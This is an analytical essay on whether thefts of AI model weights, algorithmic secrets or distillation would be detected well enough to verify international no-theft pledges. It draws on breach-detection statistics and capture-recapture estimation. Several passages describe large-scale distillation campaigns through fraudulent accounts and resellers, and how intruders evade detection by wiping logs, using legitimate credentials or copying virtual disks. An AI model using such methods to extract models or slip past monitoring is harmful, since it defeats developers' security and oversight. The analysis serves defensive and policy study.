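# Would AI developers know they had been robbed? Breach detection data and the verification of no-theft pledges

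## What has to be noticed before a theft can count as a broken promise

A no-theft pledge is a state's commitment not to steal another country's commercial AI technology or knowingly support anyone who does. In 2015 the United States and China made each other a similar promise about trade secrets and hacking. The value of such a pledge depends on who, if anyone, would find out if a state broke it.

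A developer that notices a break-in can tell its government, which can then take the matter up with the other side. Most people would expect thefts to come to light this way, but companies do not always notice break-ins themselves. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), a yearly survey of the break-ins that the security firm investigates, found that the victims had discovered the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of the 2025 cases. The others heard from an outsider or from the attacker. These figures exclude break-ins that nobody discovered.

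In a joint advisory announced on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese companies of copying American AI models on an industrial scale (NSA, 2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that less than three weeks later the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". They also agreed to open a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A no-theft pledge could come up in talks like these, and before signing one, either government would want to know whether it could detect a violation by the other.

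### What there is to steal, and what a thief leaves behind

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. In a study of how to protect them, the American research organisation RAND (2024) explains that a thief would want the weights above all because they carry the result of the computing power, data and research that went into training. To run the stolen model, the thief would need only hardware and knowledge of the model's architecture (the structure that its designers fix before training), which the weights themselves may reveal.

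Weights are also bulky. Those of a leading model take up terabytes, and moving that much data out of a network (exfiltration) takes time and bandwidth. RAND considers the size an advantage for the defender because it makes copying easier to monitor or prevent. Most uses of a model do not require reading the whole file, so a developer can also put the weights behind an interface that lets staff use them but resists copying. Weight theft is therefore the most likely kind of AI theft to be detected, but detection is not guaranteed. A company that serves a model to customers has to keep it online, which limits how far it can isolate the machines that hold the weights, and a patient thief could send the file out in small pieces.

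Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods and design knowledge for building AI models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, describes how much these secrets vary. One may be a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, another a trick that a researcher can explain in a few sentences. The same secret often exists as code, in an internal document, and in the heads of the people who worked on it. Its value has little to do with its size. Experts at a workshop that RAND held for the study said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

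The traces are correspondingly faint. When an employee downloads a design document, the log entry looks like ordinary work, and an employee who remembers the document and takes a job elsewhere leaves no entry. The victim may suspect theft only when a rival's product shows the same technique, which is poor evidence because the rival may have found it independently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the time until someone else makes the same discovery as one of the factors that determine a secret's value, and for some secrets that time is only weeks. Outsiders can also lawfully work out certain methods by watching how a finished model behaves.

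The thefts that leave the least trace may not be the least important. Stolen weights give a thief one model that is ready to run, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. A state that has all of these may gain more from a document or conversation that reveals a method than from the weights.

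The third way to take a model's capabilities is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs and need not involve a break-in. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the provider's terms. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns in which, the company alleges, Chinese AI laboratories sent millions of queries to its Claude models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Some of the traffic came through resellers, who mixed it with requests from unrelated customers. Any single query could look harmless, such as a request to act as an expert data analyst. Anthropic detected the campaigns from the pattern across queries, which combined huge volumes, repetitive wording and a narrow focus on the abilities most useful for training another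 model.

In distillation, the provider itself supplies what the copier takes and can record every exchange, but it has difficulty telling the copier from a customer. The record also does not reveal a copier who never queries the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, points to a trade in conversations that third parties have already had with a model, and judges it harder to stop than direct querying. A laboratory that buys such conversations does not appear in the provider's logs, and the people who do appear there may be ordinary users.

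The drafters of a pledge would have to decide whether distillation counts as theft. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that companies and open-source groups commonly distil other AI systems in legitimate work, and that the American agencies acknowledge this. If a pledge prohibited "stealing" without defining it, the parties could dispute every distillation case, however good the evidence of what happened.

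### From a break-in to a proven violation

If a state breaks a clearly worded pledge, four things have to happen before the other side can show that it did.

1. Someone notices the intrusion or, in distillation, the suspicious pattern of queries.
2. Someone recognises it as a theft of AI technology.
3. The victim, or whoever else knows, reports it to a government.
4. The government attributes it: it establishes who carried out the theft and whether a state was behind it.

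Dwell time, one of two measures specialists use to describe the first step, is the number of days an intruder is in a network before anyone detects them. It can be measured only for intrusions that someone detects. If a company catches one spy after ten days and never catches a second, it will record a dwell time of ten days. A long dwell time is worse for the company, which wants to stop the copying, than for a pledge, because a government that learns of a theft months later can still show that the promise was broken.

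The other measure is the source of the first evidence. In internal detection, the victim's own staff or tools find it. In external notification, an outside party such as a government, security firm or customer tells the victim. In adversary notification, the attacker announces the intrusion, usually with a ransom demand. This last type is common in crime but close to useless for checking a pledge, because an extortionist has to make contact to collect, while a spy whose government has promised not to spy has every reason to keep quiet. Mandiant's investigators report that quieter intruders log in with legitimate credentials, use tools already on the system, and establish themselves on devices that cannot run standard detection software.

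Noticing an intruder does not reveal what the intruder took. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim has to reconstruct the theft from records, which may be gone. Mandiant observes that companies commonly keep their logs for ninety days, which is too short when an intruder has been inside for a year. Skilled attackers also wipe logs and disguise the changes they make to files. Some never log in to the machine whose data they want, and instead copy its virtual disk from the underlying storage system, where the machine's own security controls cannot detect the copying. A developer may therefore know that a foreign intruder had access to the servers that held its weights, but not whether the intruder copied them.

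Mandiant advises companies that a firm unable to establish the extent of a breach may have to assume the worst and disclose it. That is prudent towards customers, but it complicates verification, because a presumed theft is a weak basis for accusing another state of breaking its promise. Missing records can lead victims to record real thefts as minor intrusions, or to report thefts that may never have happened.

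Next, a government has to learn of the theft. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which covers distillation and other misuse of its models, states that the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". This wording lets the company decide what is appropriate. A developer might tell its government about a theft because, among other reasons, it hopes for help and for action against a competitor. It might also stay silent, because news of a breach can drive away customers and bring in regulators. There is no general rule for which reasons will prevail. The answer may differ between distillation and the theft of weights, because a company can present a distillation campaign as an attack it caught, but can hardly present the loss of its weights as anything but a failure.

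Attribution involves identifying who carried out a campaign and establishing what role, if any, a state played in it. Anthropic attributed the three distillation campaigns against it to named laboratories "with high confidence". It compared internet addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and traced some accounts to individual researchers. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. By the standards of the field, this is a strong identification of the companies, but it does not establish what the Chinese state did.

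The American agencies were careful about the Chinese government's role. Their advisory named six firms: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In CyberScoop's summary, the agencies regard the practice as "tacitly encouraged but not directed" by the political leadership in Beijing. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the allegation that the extraction probably went on with the Chinese government's awareness. Awareness alone does not break a promise not to steal or knowingly support theft. Tacit encouragement might, but China's lawyers would contest that. Three agencies can therefore name the companies, describe their methods and list the models those companies copied without showing that a state broke its promise.

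### Why the victim's knowledge looks like a ceiling

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as those that make each party to an agreement more confident that the other is complying, usually by revealing breaches. The classic example comes from nuclear arms control. Missile silos are large and fixed in place, and from the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's by satellite. Each agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what they were there to observe. Each state could therefore check for itself, without needing a third party to notice anything first.

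Parts of AI development resemble the silo. Scher and Thiergart, for instance, propose that inspectors visit data centres and count the chips. A stolen model is different because the theft leaves nothing missing, and the copy can sit on any sufficiently large set of disks in the thief's country, where it looks like every other file. Any evidence tends to lie inside the network of the victim, a private company.

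A limit on verification seems to follow. Call the chance that the party checking compliance discovers a violation, if one happens, the detection probability. Suppose that this party relies on victims' reports. A victim can report only a theft that it has learned of, so the thefts that come to the government's attention are a subset of the thefts that victims learn of, and for any one theft

detection probability ≤ share of thefts that victims learn of.

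The two sides are equal only if victims recognise and report every theft they learn of. Any failure at those steps lowers the left side, and failures of attribution further lower the chance of a proven violation. If victims learned of three thefts in ten, governments could not raise the figure above three in ten, however diligently they worked afterwards. For arms controllers, effective verification usually also requires detecting a violation early enough for the other side to respond.

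The arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that the government hears of thefts only from victims. External notifications cast doubt on this, because when an intelligence agency warns a company of a theft, the government knew before the victim did. An agency might also say nothing to protect its source, and the theft would then count as detected although the victim never learned of it. An insider at the thief's laboratory could also reveal the theft; Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for checking a wide range of claims. Every theft that a government learns of in these ways, but the victim never does, raises the detection probability without raising the supposed ceiling.

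How far the true figure could exceed the ceiling depends on the number of such thefts. The ceiling itself is also hard to establish. Investigators can count the intrusions that victims learned of, but to calculate what share of all intrusions these make up, they would need to know the total, including intrusions that nobody has found.

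## Incident-response caseloads: how long intruders stay and who finds them

Most public knowledge of how intrusions are discovered comes from the firms that companies hire after a break-in. Their investigators try to establish when the intruder arrived and who noticed first, and some firms publish yearly totals. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives the most detail on both points. It covers targeted attacks that the firm identified in 2025, during more than 500,000 hours of investigation worldwide.

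### What Mandiant counts

Mandiant's data cover only companies that learned of an intrusion and hired the firm to investigate. They exclude companies that removed the intruder with their own staff or hired a competitor. This could skew the results in either direction. A company with a strong security team may have less need of outside help, in which case Mandiant's clients would be slower than other companies to notice an intruder. But clients who can afford a leading investigator can presumably afford decent monitoring too.

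The rounded percentages Mandiant prints for dwell time fit a total of about 400 cases, about 54 of which involved ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand payment). That is fewer cases than half a million hours might suggest, but enough for a median across the whole caseload. Figures for one region or one kind of attacker are based on far fewer cases and can change sharply from year to year.

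The median dwell time, the period between an intruder's entry and detection, was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. About 42 per cent of the intrusions were detected within a week, but 38 per cent went undetected for more than a month and about 6 per cent for more than a year.

State espionage cases are the relevant ones for a no-theft pledge, and in them intruders stayed for a median of 122 days. Mandiant found the same median for North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get hired by foreign companies and send their earnings to the regime. Several stayed for more than a year.

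The IT workers matter to AI developers because they are insiders who log in with accounts the company gave them, as a recruited or planted employee of an AI laboratory would. But their motive is a salary, which gives them a reason to stay as long as possible, and every month brings another chance of exposure. An insider who wanted one design document could copy it in the first week and resign in the second. The 122-day figure therefore comes from people whose employers had plenty of time to catch them.

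Some of the longer dwell times are probably underestimates, because when older logs are gone, investigators have to date the entry from the earliest surviving trace of the intruder.

### Who finds the intruder

In 2025, 52 per cent of victims found the first evidence themselves, 34 per cent heard from an outsider and 14 per cent heard from the attacker. Mandiant also separates ransomware cases from all other intrusions.

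| Mandiant's 2025 cases | All | Ransomware | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim found the first evidence | 52% | 41% | 53% |
| Outsider told the victim | 34% | 15% | 37% |
| Attacker told the victim | 14% | 44% | 10% |
| Detected within a week | 41.5% | 48.1% | 40.5% |
| After 8 to 30 days | 20.1% | 29.6% | 18.7% |
| After 31 days to 6 months | 26.7% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| After 6 months to a year | 5.6% | 3.7% | 5.9% |
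| After more than a year | 6.0% | 0% | 7.0% |

Attackers told the victim about the intrusion in a tenth of the cases without ransomware, because some criminals steal data without encrypting it and threaten to publish it.

Median dwell time was 9 days when the victim found the intruder, 7 when the attacker made contact, and longer when an outsider gave the warning (25 days in Mandiant's text and 26 in its chart). Outsiders may be slower because they have to come across the intrusion indirectly, perhaps while investigating another victim. They may also get the harder cases, which the victim's own tools had already missed.

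A thief who wants secrecy sends no ransom note, so the 52 per cent needs adjusting before anyone applies it to espionage. Leaving out the cases that attackers announced gives

52 / (52 + 34) = 52 / 86 ≈ 60 per cent.

Mandiant's figures for cases without ransomware give nearly the same share, 53 out of 90, or 59 per cent. So do its figures for the Americas, where victims found 50 per cent of intrusions, outsiders found 33 per cent and attackers announced 17 per cent. On this evidence, victims discover about three in five of the intrusions that attackers do not announce.

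The 60 per cent is not the rate for espionage, because excluding cases with ransom notes still leaves many criminals who were caught before they could send one. Of the attacking groups that Mandiant encountered in 2025, it classed 41 per cent as financially motivated and 16 per cent as espionage, and could not determine the motive of 37 per cent. The 60 per cent therefore mostly describes how companies catch intruders who are not known to be spies.

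Spies use quieter methods, which also makes them harder for victims to detect themselves. Mandiant's breakdown by detection route does not list spies separately, but the dwell times offer a clue. Half of the intruders that victims found themselves had been there for nine days or less, while half of the known spies had been there for more than four months. Spies are evidently rare among the intruders that victims found quickly, but they could still be common among those found slowly. This does not prove that outsiders find most spies, but it makes 60 per cent look optimistic rather than neutral.

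Another weakness of the adjustment is that it assumes victims and outsiders would eventually have found the announced cases in the usual proportions. In 44 per cent of the ransomware cases, the victim did not know about the intruder until the attacker revealed the intrusion. Some of these intrusions might never have been discovered if the attackers had kept quiet. But the attackers' median stay was only five days, which gave defenders much less time to find them than a spy usually does.

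The exact number is also unreliable. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the share of victims who found the intruder themselves rose from 41 per cent in 2024 to 60 per cent in 2025, and in Japan and the Asia-Pacific region it rose from 31 to 49 per cent. Mandiant probably investigated a different mix of cases, since companies across whole continents are unlikely to have improved so much in a year.

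### Why dwell times fell

Mandiant's series goes back to 2011, when the median was 416 days and outsiders alerted 94 per cent of the victims.

| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Victims who found the intruder themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | 37% |
| 2015 | 146 | 47% |
| 2017 | 101 | 62% |
| 2019 | 56 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
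| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

Dwell time fell almost without interruption until 2023, when it reached 10 days, while the share of victims who found the intruder themselves rose until 2017 and has gone up and down since. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the announcement that accompanied the report, interprets the latest rise, from 43 to 52 per cent, as a sign that organisations are improving their internal visibility. That may be right, but the share is still ten points below its 2017 level.

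Ransom notes and other announcements by attackers do little to explain the short dwell times in the 2025 data, although ransomware could be expected to reduce dwell time because attackers who announce themselves cut their own stay short. Such announcements account for 14 per cent of cases, while 61.6 per cent of all cases came to light within 30 days. Even if every announced case came to light that quickly, the other 47.6 points would have to come from the remaining 86 per cent of cases. At least 55 per cent of those cases therefore came to light within 30 days, so their median dwell time would still be under 30 days.

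The median stay also fell in cases that victims discovered themselves, from 56 days in 2015, the first year for which Mandiant gives the figure, to 9 days in 2025. Ransom notes revealed none of these intrusions. Ransomware cases did not lower the 2025 figure either, because victims who discovered a ransomware intruder themselves took a median of 12 days.

A change in the kind of attacker probably explains more of the fall. Mandiant's long series does not separate spies from criminals, but if the 2011 cases were mostly espionage, the fair comparison is between 416 days and the 122 days for espionage in 2025. That is a fall by a factor of 3.4, whereas the headline figure fell by a factor of 30. The remaining factor of nearly nine would then reflect the arrival of criminals who work fast and take less trouble to hide. The first two rows of the table also suggest that the caseload changed. Victims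 found 6 per cent of the intruders themselves in 2011 and 37 per cent a year later, and corporate security is unlikely to have improved that much in one year.

Defenders have probably become quicker at catching spies, but by much less than the headline figure suggests. The 14-day figure largely reflects criminal intrusions, so it is not a reliable measure of how long it takes to notice a state-backed theft.

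### Other records, other clocks

Other firms' figures vary with the kinds of attack they see. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers November 2024 to October 2025 and draws on the company's own cases and those of police forces, forensic firms, law firms and insurers. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) says the Verizon report includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries. Ransomware was involved in 48 per cent of them, compared with 13 per cent of Mandiant's investigations. The security firm S-RM handled more than 800 incidents in 2025, and DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) also names ransomware as the dominant threat in that caseload.

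Verizon's headline findings for 2026 cover how attackers get in and what they do next, but not how long breaches take to discover. Nearly half of the breaches involved ransomware, so even with a large data set, a median discovery time would reveal little about spies unless espionage cases were reported separately.

IBM's yearly study of the cost of breaches gives a much longer time than Mandiant does. Companies took a mean of 247 days to identify and contain a breach, six days more than in the 2025 study, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. The gap is partly due to IBM including the time between discovering a breach and containing it. It is also partly due to IBM using a mean, which a few very long intrusions can raise, while Mandiant uses a median.

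California's data breach notices show the size of that second effect. The state requires companies to notify residents when someone breaches their unencrypted personal information, and its attorney general publishes the notices. Xu and Nguyen (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, collected 2,123 of them from 2012 to 2020. The median time from breach to identification was 20 days, and the mean was 102. Companies identified 18 per cent of the breaches on the day they happened, but the slowest identification took 3,140 days, more than eight years. A writer could therefore correctly report that companies take "about three weeks" or "over three months", depending on whether they used the median or the mean.

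These notices cover more than one security firm's clients, so they are a useful check on Mandiant, and their median of 20 days is close to its 14. But 37 per cent of them lack the date of the breach or the date of identification, so no one can calculate how long discovery took in those cases. *The Dark Web and Capital Markets* (Brau, Itkonen and colleagues, 2025) uses a commercial database with the same problem. Of its 977 breaches disclosed between 2019 and 2025, only 385, or 39 per cent, have a record of when the company first became aware. Those companies took an average of 42 days to discover the breach and another 89 to disclose it.

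The missing records may well be the slow detections. A company that catches an intruder after two days can usually say when the breach began and when it was discovered. A company whose intruder arrived before its oldest logs may not know when the breach began. The averages would then describe the better-documented and probably faster cases. An older study, *When to Invest in Security?* (Farhang and Grossklags, 2017), had even less timing data. It examined 1,795 publicly reported hacking and malware incidents and found an exact discovery time for only 150. The mean time to discovery was 198 days, and defenders had discovered only a third of the 150 within 60 days.

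The notification records also show how long a discovered breach can stay out of public view. Brau and colleagues studied thirty companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange that lost data in the MOVEit file-transfer breach. The first disclosed it four to five months later, and the largest group took more than a year. Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, found that reporting delays were getting longer in notices from eight American states.

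A more basic limitation of these records is that the law may not require a developer to report AI theft. State notification laws cover personal information. Model weights or a paper on training methods would not normally contain personal information as those laws define it, so a developer could lose either without owing anyone a notice under them. American securities rules require a listed company to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company makes that judgement itself. For 2022, before the present rule, the American securities regulator counted 35 reports of material cyber incidents among 71,505 filings of the type that companies use for significant events, according to Brau and colleagues.

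### Detection often comes after the theft

Whether a stay of two weeks or four months is long depends on how quickly a thief can take the data. Specialists call the interval between an intruder's entry and the first removal of data the time to exfiltration. Records of it are scarce, and Farhang and Grossklags found exact values for only five of their 1,795 incidents.

In one of the five cases, data left after 2 days and the victim noticed after 15. The intervals were 7 and 10 days in another, two weeks and a month in a third, and two months and a year in a fourth. In the fifth, data left after 2 days, but the database records the time to discovery only as "days". The theft clearly preceded discovery in all four cases where the two times can be compared. Four old cases are weak evidence, and a database of reported breaches overrepresents successful thefts. But these cases do show that a company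 can discover an intruder within ten days, which is quick by the usual standards, and still be too late to prevent the theft.

More recent extortion cases follow the same order, because a criminal has to steal the data before threatening to publish it. In one campaign that Mandiant investigated, attackers exploited a flaw in Oracle's business software in August 2025, and the extortion emails went out in September.

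Mandiant found evidence of data theft in only 40 per cent of its 2025 investigations, so detecting an intrusion often does not establish that data was stolen.

The first removal of data is only an early step in stealing model weights, because the file is so large. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and the intruder can reach them throughout a stay of 122 days. Sending the whole file in that time would require an average of about 1.5 megabits per second, less than streaming a high-definition film. In nine days, the median stay for intruders whom victims find themselves, it would take about 21 megabits per second, which a busy company's network could also carry easily. The file's size therefore protects a developer mainly against intruders who try to take it quickly, though a developer that watches or limits traffic from the machines holding the weights could still notice either flow.

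The comparison is worse for algorithmic secrets. An intruder can copy a document out in less than a second, so no realistic dwell time is short enough to prevent the loss.

### The intruders nobody found

All these figures leave out the intruders whom nobody found, and that matters far more than the differences between one firm's caseload and another's.

Write d for the detected share, the fraction of all intrusions that anyone ever discovers. If F(t) is the fraction of the discovered intrusions that came to light within t days, then

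share of all intrusions discovered within t days = d × F(t).

F(t) is one half at the observed median by definition. If d is 0.6 and the observed median is 14 days, the share of all intrusions discovered within 14 days is 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 per cent. Another 30 per cent are discovered later, and 40 per cent are never discovered.

The median time to discovery for all intrusions, including those never discovered, is the time at which d × F(t) reaches one half, where d is the share of intrusions that are ever discovered and F(t) is the share of those discovered by time t. If d is 0.6, F(t) has to reach 0.5 / 0.6, or 83 per cent. In Mandiant's data, 62 per cent of cases came to light within 30 days and 88 per cent within six months, so the median would lie between one and six months, probably in the later part of that range. If d is below one half, more than half of intrusions are never discovered,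 so there is no overall median.

Applying several values of d to Mandiant's 2025 distribution shows how much depends on it.

| Detected share, d | All intrusions discovered within 14 days | Within six months | Median for all intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 88% | 14 days |
| 0.8 | 40% | 71% | just over a month |
| 0.6 | 30% | 53% | one to six months |
| 0.4 | 20% | 35% | none |

Every row is compatible with the published median of 14 days, so Mandiant would report the same figure whether defenders eventually catch every intruder or miss most of them.

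The same calculation works for spies, but with a separate value of d, the share ever detected. If d is 40 per cent for spies and the median time to detection is 122 days, then only one spy in five is found within four months and three in five are never found. Spies take more trouble to hide, so their d is probably lower than that of intruders in general, but the caseload does not show by how much. The figures on who discovers intrusions need the same correction. Victims found the first evidence in 52 per cent of Mandiant's cases, and if d were 0.6 overall, they would have found it in 31 per cent of all intrusions.

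A published median dwell time can rise because defenders have improved. Suppose defenders discover 60 of 100 intrusions, with dwell times distributed as in Mandiant's data and a median of 14 days. The next year brings 100 similar intrusions. Defenders discover 60 of them as quickly as before, and better tools help them find another 20 that would previously have escaped them, each after 300 days. The median for all 80 is the time within which defenders found two thirds of the original 60, which is more than a month. Detection would seem much slower to a reader of the annual report, even though defenders found 20 more intruders and took no longer to find the others.

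The median time intruders went undetected rose from 11 to 14 days in 2025. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to long-running espionage and North Korean IT workers, and the share of espionage groups among the attackers it encountered doubled from 8 to 16 per cent. This could mean that there were more spies, which would be bad news for a no-theft pledge, or that investigators caught more of the spies who were already there, which would be good news. Which explanation is right cannot be determined from the median alone.

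Waiting for late discoveries solves only part of the problem. An intrusion that began in 2025 and surfaces in 2028 will appear in the figures for 2028, and actuaries can predict such late reports. Avanzi and colleagues use the delays in past notices to estimate how many breaches have already happened but will be reported later. This works because late reports eventually arrive and reveal the typical delay. A theft that no one ever reports leaves no delay to measure, so researchers need evidence from outside the caseload to estimate how many such thefts there are.

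## Estimating the intrusions that nobody recorded

A single list of discovered intrusions can't show what share d of all intrusions was detected, but two lists compiled by different people can help estimate it. The more the lists overlap, the fewer intrusions both have probably missed. Capture-recapture uses this overlap to estimate the total. Biologists use the method to count animals, and epidemiologists and criminologists use it to count drug users, homeless people and victims of crime.

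### Counting from the overlap

In *The Undiscovered*, a column on measuring security, Geer (2015) explains the method with frogs in a pond. Someone catches 41 frogs, bands them and puts them back. A week later they catch 62, six of which have bands. If bands are as common in the pond as in the second catch, the pond holds 41 × 62 / 6 frogs, or about 424. Geer recommends a correction for small samples, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, lowering the estimate to 377.

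For intrusions, two sources take the place of the two catches. If one source knows of n1 cases, the other knows of n2, and m cases are on both lists, then

total ≈ n1 × n2 / m.

Suppose a security firm knows of 40 intrusions and a government agency knows of 30, with 12 on both lists.

1. The firm knows of 12 of the agency's 30 cases, or 40 per cent.
2. If the agency's cases are typical, the firm also knows of 40 per cent of all intrusions.
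3. The firm's 40 cases are therefore 40 per cent of the total, which must be 100.
4. The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different intrusions, so 42 are missing from both.

If nobody else has discovered any of the 42, d is 58 per cent.

### What the formula assumes

The formula works only if the two sources find their cases independently. Suppose the firm tells the agency about ten intrusions that the agency had missed. The agency's list grows to 40 and the overlap to 22, so the formula gives a total of 40 × 40 / 22, or about 73. The estimated number missing from both lists has fallen from 42 to 15, although nobody has discovered a new intrusion. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call such shared cases "precaptured" and compare sharing them to setting aside some of the fish from one net and counting them again in the next.

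Sources can also overlap too little. A company that has hired one security firm has little reason to hire its competitor, so the two firms may share few cases even if they miss few between them. If the lists of 40 and 30 had only 4 cases in common, the formula would give a total of 300.

The estimate is also accurate only if every intrusion is equally easy to find. In practice, both lists tend to include the clumsy intruders and miss the careful ones, which makes the estimated total too low. If the example had another 100 intrusions that neither source could find, the lists and their overlap would not change. The formula would still give a total of 100, and so a d of 58 per cent, when the true value was 29 per cent.

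Finally, the population has to be closed, meaning that both sources draw on the same set of intrusions. If the agency's list includes countries where the firm has no clients, those cases lengthen the list but cannot add to the overlap, so the estimate is too high. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population across seven cities*, a study in Cambodia, warns that even children who came or left during two days of counting would inflate its result. Failing to recognise that the same case is on both lists also inflates the estimate.

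The two lists do not reveal whether they are independent. Statisticians measure dependence with an odds ratio: the odds that a case on the agency's list is also on the firm's, divided by the same odds for cases that are not on the agency's list. An odds ratio of one means independence, and a higher one means that the sources tend to find the same cases. In the example, 28 cases are only on the firm's list, 18 are only on the agency's and 12 are on both, so

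missing from both = odds ratio × 28 × 18 / 12 = odds ratio × 42.

| Odds ratio | Missing from both lists | Total | Share discovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 79 | 73% |
| 1 | 42 | 100 | 58% |
| 2 | 84 | 142 | 41% |
| 5 | 210 | 268 | 22% |

All four rows fit the 58 known cases perfectly, so choosing between them requires knowing how the firm and the agency work.

A third list lets analysts estimate how strongly pairs of sources depend on each other, but they still have to assume something about how all three interact. Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that some untestable assumption of this kind is unavoidable, and that models which fit the data equally well can give arbitrarily different totals. They argue that analysts should not publish an estimate if they cannot justify an assumption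 for the data at hand.

Jones and colleagues estimated the number of problem drug users in England in 2009–10 from lists of people in drug treatment, arrested for possession or on probation. The lists contained 192,551 different users. Four models fitted the overlaps between the lists perfectly, but their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing a model selects the one with the highest estimate, which experts consider infeasible.

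### Ransomware in the Netherlands

*Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025), a Dutch study, is the most useful application to computer intrusions. It combined three sources from 2019 to 2022: 434 police reports, 69 cases from the country's leading incident-response firm, and 61 entries from leak pages, where ransomware groups expose victims who refuse to pay. Removing duplicates by matching the victim's name, the company's size and the time of the attack left 477 different attacks.

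| Company size | On at least one list | Missing from all three (95% interval) | Estimated total | Share on a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 250 employees) | 57 | 81 (55 to 123) | 138 | 41% |
| Medium (51 to 250) | 88 | 131 (98 to 190) | 219 | 40% |
| Small (up to 50) | 332 | 2,373 (1,273 to 7,057) | 2,705 | 12% |

Meurs and colleagues consider the estimate for small companies unreliable. The intervals imply that the three lists contained between 32 and 51 per cent of attacks on large companies and between 32 and 47 per cent of attacks on medium ones.

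The sources were not independent. The police knew of 48 of the attacks on large companies and the incident-response firm knew of 11, with 10 on both lists. The two-list formula gives 48 × 11 / 10, or about 53 attacks, fewer than the 57 on record. Companies that hire an incident-response firm evidently tend to go to the police as well. Pairing the leak pages with the police list gives an estimate of 91 attacks, and pairing the leak pages with the firm's list gives 70.

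Meurs and colleagues therefore used a model that allows for some of these links, including the one between the police and the firm, but assumes no direct link between the police and the leak pages. Adding that link makes one standard measure of fit slightly worse and another slightly better. But it raises the estimated number of missing attacks on large companies from 81 to 169, far outside the published interval, and lowers the estimated share of all such attacks that appear on at least one list from 41 to 25 per cent. The interval covers only chance variation and assumes the model is right.

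Meurs and colleagues attribute this instability to the small companies. When they left those companies out, they estimated 81 missing attacks for large companies and 130 for medium ones, almost exactly their main result. This is somewhat reassuring, but a cautious reader might still put the share between a quarter and a half.

They also compare their results with a national survey of businesses and report close agreement. The two agree well on reporting, where 48 per cent of large companies in the survey that had suffered an attack said they had told the police. They agree less well on the number of attacks, since the survey implies that 3.2 per cent of large companies suffer one each year and the capture-recapture estimate implies 1.3 per cent. Meurs and colleagues suggest that the survey also counted failed attacks and companies affected through a supplier. If it did not, the three lists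 contained a smaller share of attacks than the estimate suggests.

### Unreported is not the same as unnoticed

A company that receives a ransom demand knows it has been attacked, so for ransomware d must be close to 100 per cent. Victims almost certainly noticed the Dutch attacks missing from all three lists, but did not report them to the police or take them to that firm, and the attackers did not publicise them. The study therefore measures how often an attack gets on record rather than d.

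The study's 41 and 40 per cent figures count attacks that appear on any of the three lists, but they are easily mistaken for rates of detection or of reporting to the police. Computer Weekly's *Dutch police disrupt half of ransomware operations, finds embedded PHD student* reports that only 40 per cent of attacks on large and medium companies are "detected", and the study's own abstract describes both figures as attacks reported to the police. The police list alone contained 48 of the estimated 138 attacks on large companies, or 35 per cent.

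*Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) sets out the steps by which an incident gets into a database: someone has to detect it, someone has to report it, and someone has to record it. If r is the share of discovered incidents that people go on to report and record, then

share of incidents on record = d × r.

For Dutch ransomware at large companies, this is roughly 1 × 0.41. If 41 per cent of espionage cases were on record, d could range from 41 per cent, if victims reported every case they found, to nearly 100 per cent, if they left most of them unreported. The remedy would be better detection in the first case and a duty to report in the second.

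Bellert, Günster and Kozbur (2026), in *Estimating Dark Figures of Crime*, try to estimate the hidden total from a single list. They treat each police record of a cybercrime against a company as the result of two events: the crime occurred, and it came to official attention. They separate the two by looking for factors that affect only one, such as a new legal duty to report, which should change how many crimes the police hear about but not how many take place. They estimate that more than 99 per cent of incidents at companies in the Swiss cantons of St Gallen and Zug go unrecorded.

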